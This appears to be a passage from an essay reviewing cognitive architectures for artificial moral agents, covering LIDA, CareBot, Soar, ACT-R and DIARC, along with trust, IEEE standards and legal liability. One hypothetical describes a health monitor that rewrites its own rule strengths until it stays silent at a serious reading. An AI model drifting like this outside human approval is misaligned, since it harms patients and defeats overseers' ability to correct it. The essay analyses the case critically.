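Researchers in the field use the word "autonomous" loosely. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015) note in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* that people apply it to everything from systems that merely react to their surroundings to architectures that reflect much of human cognition.

The 2020 paper tries to define autonomy more precisely by separating it from automation. A washing machine is automatic because, once started, it moves from one cycle to the next without help. By the same standard, the paper suggests, a car that drives itself between cities might be automatic rather than autonomous, however clever its software. Autonomy in the old Greek sense means giving oneself one's own law, which the car has not done. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is still disputed.

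Cervantes, López and Cervantes say that a truly autonomous agent needs norms that govern its decisions and the ability to learn and reason. Learning must be able to change its values and preferences as well as its knowledge and skills. The agent also needs a motivational system, since motives start and regulate behaviour. The proposal refers to human needs such as safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation, but it isn't obvious which of these a machine should have. An agent in a simulation of corruption might well need a desire for status, but a care robot with a need for esteem could start to prefer patients who praise it.

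Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant would find this definition too permissive. For Kant, autonomous people bind themselves to a law that they have reason to accept and that holds even when they would prefer to ignore it. An agent that can rewrite any of its values in response to a bad experience is closer to the opposite of autonomous in this sense, because its values don't bind it.

The health monitor example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the monitor can adjust the strength of its own rules, and most of its alarms turn out to be false. After each false alarm, the patient is cross and the monitor registers guilt for having ignored the patient's wishes. The strength of the rule about respecting those wishes gradually rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and at the next serious reading the monitor stays silent. Each adjustment was a sensible response to experience, but the monitor cannot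 identify the result as a mistake because it now evaluates its decisions by the revised rules.

The designers could protect some norms from revision or require a person to approve each change. Both precautions are sensible, but they make the agent less autonomous as Cervantes, López and Cervantes define autonomy. They call for learning that will improve the agent's behaviour, but don't specify who decides what counts as an improvement or which norms should be protected.

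Builders have hardly had to face this problem yet. Of the nine systems Hajdas reviewed, only a later version of Plebe's network changed its moral framework over time. The others mostly relied on fixed theories that their programmers wrote in.

### Self-control

An agent with motives of its own also needs a way to resist them. The John Templeton Foundation (2020) describes self-control as the ability to deal adequately with conflicts in which a person is tempted by one option but can see that another is better. Self-control therefore helps an agent act on its judgments. Bello and Bridewell regard it as a foundation for any ethical system. If an agent gives in to every temptation, following an ethical theory such as utilitarianism will not lead it to do any more good.

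They built a simple version in ARCADIA, a cognitive architecture designed partly to explain intentional action. As Hajdas describes the test, an agent in a small grid world is carrying a green key back to its base, which counts as the morally good thing to do. It comes across a yellow key, which it would be wrong to take. The agent passes if it leaves the yellow key and carries on with the green one.

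The agent can do this, but the programmers did much of the hard work by specifying in the software that the two actions conflict. The agent never had to discover that picking up the yellow key would be giving in to temptation. People often give in because they don't notice that a small indulgence goes against something they care about. Bello and Bridewell acknowledge that the model is incomplete and fell short of their original plans. They want it to represent desires better, which is important because an agent that doesn't much want the yellow key needs no self-control to leave it alone.

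A more capable version could help the health monitor by holding it to its rules when an anxious state was pushing it to keep quiet. It would not help once the rules themselves had drifted, because the monitor would then be using its self-control to follow the wrong rule.

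## Ethical agents built so far, and the conditions for their use

The usefulness argument in the 2020 paper depends on the factual claim that agents built with existing architectures cannot process ethical information. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) wrote that no cognitive architecture had "even rudimentary moral or ethical competence". By such competence Scheutz meant the ability to judge situations by norms and values and then make sound decisions.

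By then, researchers had worked out how LIDA, one of the paper's four architectures, might make moral decisions, and had built a small part of the design. Cervantes and colleagues cite this design when they discuss moral emotions.

### How LIDA would make a moral decision

The fullest account comes from Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. They argue that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for everything else. In LIDA, those mechanisms run in a rapid cycle:

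1. The agent recognises objects and events around it and combines them with related memories to form a model of its current situation.
2. Small programs search the model, each for one kind of thing. They bundle up what they find, and the bundles compete for attention.
3. LIDA broadcasts the winning bundle to all its other parts.
4. The broadcast activates stored templates, each of which links a situation to an action and its likely result.
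5. The agent selects one action and carries it out.

The authors estimate that people go through five to ten such cycles a second. The idea of the broadcast comes from global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness, in which a person is conscious of whatever information is available to the whole mind at once.

Each feeling in LIDA is always positive or always negative, but its strength varies. A strong feeling helps its bundle win the competition for attention, and it can make a particular action more or less likely. The agent acquires values as feelings become attached to people, objects and actions, and each attachment grows stronger when it comes to the agent's attention. These values needn't be good. Wallach and colleagues point out that negative feelings may become attached to anyone outside the agent's own group, which could create a prejudice.

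Most decisions take one cycle, but an unfamiliar or difficult one takes many. One example is an employee who is tempted to copy the company's expensive Photoshop software onto a home computer. A small program proposes the idea, which starts a timer. The idea also brings back from memory the rule against stealing. A second program uses that rule to object, which stops and resets the timer. A third may support the proposal, perhaps because the employee would use the software mostly for work, and this restarts the timer. If the timer runs out before another objection arrives, the agent copies the software.

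An agent like this could deliberate forever, so the designers added safeguards. Proposals and objections both weaken each time they reach attention, and each restart shortens the timer slightly. This forces a decision, but a strong desire can outlast a sound objection that the agent has never answered. Wallach and colleagues accept that the agent might act on strong impulses without considering other people's needs, and they call the model "morally neutral".

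An agent that applies the general rule often enough forms a more specific rule against copying software without a licence. This specific rule becomes linked to negative feelings and stops the proposal to copy from arising, so the agent no longer has to deliberate. This would improve on a fixed list of prohibitions, because the agent would have learned for itself where the general rule applies. In 2010, however, this was still a plan, and the developers had built only part of the system.

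### CareBot

Madl and Franklin (2015), in *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture*, tested part of LIDA on a simulated care robot called CareBot. The robot moves around a simple two-dimensional world with patients, a kitchen, a power socket and supplies of food, drink and medicine. It fetches things for the patients, alerts carers if someone shows no vital signs and recharges itself when necessary.

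In their main example, CareBot is bringing food to one patient when another calls out. One bundle contains the nearby patient and the goal of delivering the food, and another contains the call. Normally the delivery should win, but if the call is a medical emergency, a detector gives it much more strength and CareBot goes to the caller. The decision takes a single cycle. The priority is sensible, but it comes from the programmers, who decided how strongly an emergency should register.

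Madl and Franklin then consider a harder case, in which the first patient is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert. The designers could add a sugar detector linked to a feeling of concern, which would lead CareBot to call a carer or doctor. If it couldn't reach anyone, it would have to weigh the patient's right to choose against the danger to their health. It could do this by simulating both options and letting proposals and objections compete, as in the Photoshop example.

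The developers had not yet given LIDA the ability to deliberate in this way, although an earlier program called IDA, which found new postings for US sailors, could do so. CareBot could therefore decide which patient's needs were more urgent, but it could not work through a conflict between two moral considerations.

### Soar, ACT-R and DIARC

Other groups built agents that respond to a wider range of morally relevant facts. Van Dang, Tran and colleagues at Dong-A University in South Korea connected Soar to standard robot software so that a humanoid robot could refuse a request (*Implementation of a Refusable Human-Robot Interaction Task with Humanoid Robot*, 2017). The same group considered requests for food in *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (2017).

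Hajdas describes this second system as a simulation that uses health data about members of a family. It scores the utility of each possible response, such as bringing the food, refusing, or partly obeying by suggesting something else, and chooses the one with the highest score. The test checked only whether the program did this correctly, not whether its choices were ethical. A competent adult may be entitled to an unhealthy meal, and the robot would allow for that only if its designers had included it in the scores. A follow-up by Van Dang, Jun and colleagues (2018), *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot*, again used Soar for food delivery, with a focus on elderly and ill people.

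The ACT-R system is a storytelling agent that encourages people to follow COVID-19 rules. Augello, Citta' and colleagues designed it for a robot, but pandemic restrictions forced them to use an animated one on a screen (*A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R*, 2021). The agent asks what the user knows and intends to do. If the user seems unwilling to wear a mask, it argues for masks, and then asks the user to imagine being allergic to the material. If the designers switched on its "open-minded" profile before the conversation, the agent offers an alternative that suits the allergy.

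They tested the system on 63 people, according to the paper's abstract (Hajdas says 64). Users rated how ethical, persuasive and engaging the agent was. Hajdas reports that the ethical approach made people more inclined to reconsider their beliefs, although some noticed a mismatch between the agent's storytelling and its moral stance. Tests with users are unusual in the field, but this one measured users' impressions of the agent rather than whether it acted ethically. The agent also chose at random from a set of persuasive techniques that included appeals to authority and to popular opinion. People might well find such an agent open-minded and convincing even when its argument was poor.

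DIARC is an architecture for robots that work on their own for long periods. In the study that Hajdas reviewed, a physical robot checked on social distancing by entering rooms and photographing the people inside. It refused to take photographs in a room it recognised as a washroom, and could explain why. The robot could therefore judge the same action differently depending on the room, which a simple ban on photography would not allow. But the researchers counted the test as a success if the robot refused in the washroom, so the result shows little about how it would handle a norm that its programmers hadn't supplied.

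There may be no comparable work on iCub. None of the systems that Hajdas reviewed uses it, but Hajdas could easily have missed one that does, because the search terms included Soar, LIDA and ACT-R but not iCub.

The claim in the 2020 paper is therefore too strong. In 2017, at least one Soar agent was already using health information to decide whether to obey a request, and the later ACT-R and DIARC systems took an allergy and people's privacy into account. The claim is easier to defend if processing ethical information is understood in the sense of Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent. Such an agent has to make judgments about a variety of situations, whereas each of these agents handles one kind of situation that its designers prepared in advance.

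### A review of nine systems

Hajdas searched for working systems that combine moral reasoning with a cognitive architecture and found nine. Three model human moral judgment, and six are artificial agents meant to behave well. The nine include the LIDA, Soar, ACT-R and DIARC systems, the Clarion models, ARCADIA's test of self-control and the later version of Plebe's network. One of the remaining two has simulated agents that choose whether to hit, yield to, greet or ignore one another, and the other is a military agent that decides whether to carry out a drone strike that might kill civilians.

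No two of the nine studies used the same architecture, and they shared no benchmark. Most of the agents chose from a few preprogrammed options. Of the six artificial agents, only the storyteller had a dedicated validation study. On this evidence, most tests were still as simple and controlled as those in the 2019 survey.

The lack of repetition is partly due to which papers the review included, since the South Korean group used Soar more than once. But this was one group continuing its own work. Hajdas found no study that gave several architectures the same moral task, so there is still no good evidence about which architecture would be best to add ethics to.

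Hajdas wrote this bachelor's thesis alone in ten weeks, with some help from an AI tool in extracting information from the papers. Hajdas judged the suitability of architectures partly by how optimistic their developers were, which is weak evidence because developers tend to be hopeful about their own systems. The review also set out to exclude any system that uses a neural network, but it includes Plebe's model, which is one. That rule leaves out agents based on language models, such as Kim and Ahn's moral advisor, so the review can't show whether cognitive architectures do better than them. Hajdas concludes that architectures are "conditionally suitable" for modelling moral reasoning, which seems fair for small experiments but rather generous for anything larger.

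### Trust

Cervantes and colleagues also discuss what must be in place before people use artificial moral agents in the real world. They put trust first and mention two ways to earn it: making agents explain their decisions, and proving mathematically that agents follow their rules.

Cognitive architectures seem to have an advantage in explanation. In *Cognitive Architectures for Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Bickley and Torgler (2021) start from the complaint that modern AI is a "black box" because people sometimes cannot tell how or why it reached a conclusion. They propose cognitive architectures as a way to make AI more ethical. Hajdas cites their work and argues that these architectures make decisions easier to trace. In the dessert case, for example, a record of CareBot's decision could show that it detected sugar, that this activated concern, and that concern led it to call a carer.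 If CareBot gave the patient the dessert anyway, an engineer could look for the step that failed.

A record like this is useful, but it may not explain a decision well. A patient's family would want to know why the goal of delivering the food had outweighed concern, and hearing that one number was larger than another wouldn't help them much. Decisions are also easiest to trace in a small system. Most of the systems in Hajdas's review choose between prepared options, but Bickley and Torgler expect future AI to face dilemmas that its creators did not foresee and could not write solutions for. An architecture that had learned thousands of values from experience might be much harder to follow, especially if it used a neural network to recognise what was in front of it.

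A formal proof starts with a rule written in logic and a mathematical model of the agent. It shows that the agent cannot break the rule in any situation that the model covers. For the robot with the camera, the rule might be that it never takes a photograph while its location is "washroom". A proof could rule out every sequence of commands that would lead to such a photograph, which ordinary testing could not do. But if the robot mistook a washroom for an office, it could take the photograph without breaking the rule as written. A rule such as "respect the patient's wishes" would also be much harder to write in logic than a ban tied to a location. Cervantes and colleagues note that few methods exist for checking the ethical rules in artificial moral agents.

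Madl and Franklin suggest a more modest approach, borrowed from software development. Before adding an ability to the robot, its developers would write moral tests, each with a situation and a list of acceptable outcomes. If CareBot sees someone fall, for instance, it should call for help and check for injuries. The developers would rerun all the tests after every change, so if a new rule about recharging made the robot leave a fallen patient to go and charge, they would find out before any real patient was hurt. Madl and Franklin suggest basing the tests on legal cases and UNESCO's collections of bioethics case studies.

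They would also let the robot run the tests while in use and switch itself off if it failed one. This could catch harmful habits it had learned since leaving the laboratory, such as ignoring a patient who often called for no good reason. The shutdown would need some care, because a robot that switched off while helping someone to stand could injure them. The tests would also cover only the situations that somebody had thought of.

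### Standards

For the 2020 paper, every technical standard is implicitly ethical, because it guides people towards making good products. The authors want explicit ethical standards too, and they describe a series that the engineering association IEEE was then developing:

- P7000 is a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system.
- P7001 sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.
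- P7002 covers privacy in software that uses people's personal data.
- P7003 covers harmful bias in algorithms.
- P7004 and P7005 cover how schools handle data about children and students, and how employers handle data about staff.

IEEE has since published most of these standards, including the first two as IEEE 7000-2021 and IEEE 7001-2021. They would help with parts of the problem. For example, a care home could use the transparency standard to compare what two robots reveal about their decisions. But the standards mainly cover how people design systems and handle data, with three of the six concerning personal data, so a company could follow them all and still have no guidance on whether CareBot should hand over the dessert.

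### Legal responsibility

If an artificial moral agent harms someone, the person responsible might be its owner, its developer or its seller. Cervantes and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose owner is only a passenger. They found in 2020 that governments had mostly avoided strict rules for such cars to encourage their development, and that robots in healthcare and the military had no adequate legal framework either.

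The European Union has since partly answered the question. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court would still have to decide whether a robot that respected a diabetic patient's wish for a dessert was defective.

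The 2020 paper also cites three design proposals without explaining them or choosing between them. The first is a mandatory ethics setting, which would make every self-driving car follow the same rules in an unavoidable collision. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller support this, arguing that owners given a choice would tend to protect themselves, and that everyone would be less safe if they all did. The second is a personal ethics setting, which would let users decide how much weight the car gives their own lives compared with other people's. The third is adjustable autonomy, in which control passes between the person and the machine as the situation changes.

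Each of these arrangements would affect who should be held responsible for the result. Whoever imposed a mandatory setting would bear much of the responsibility for the choice of rules. A personal setting would shift some of that responsibility to the user, which seems reasonable for a driver who has chosen to put other people at risk, but less so for a confused patient who pressed the wrong button on a care robot. With adjustable autonomy, responsibility would depend on who was in control at the time, so the robot would have to keep a reliable record of this.

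CareBot's plan to call a carer about the dessert is a simple form of adjustable autonomy, and probably the best of the three for a care home, because it leaves the decision with someone who knows the patient and can be held to account. If no carer answers, however, the robot has to make the decision itself, using the kind of deliberation that Madl and Franklin had not yet built.
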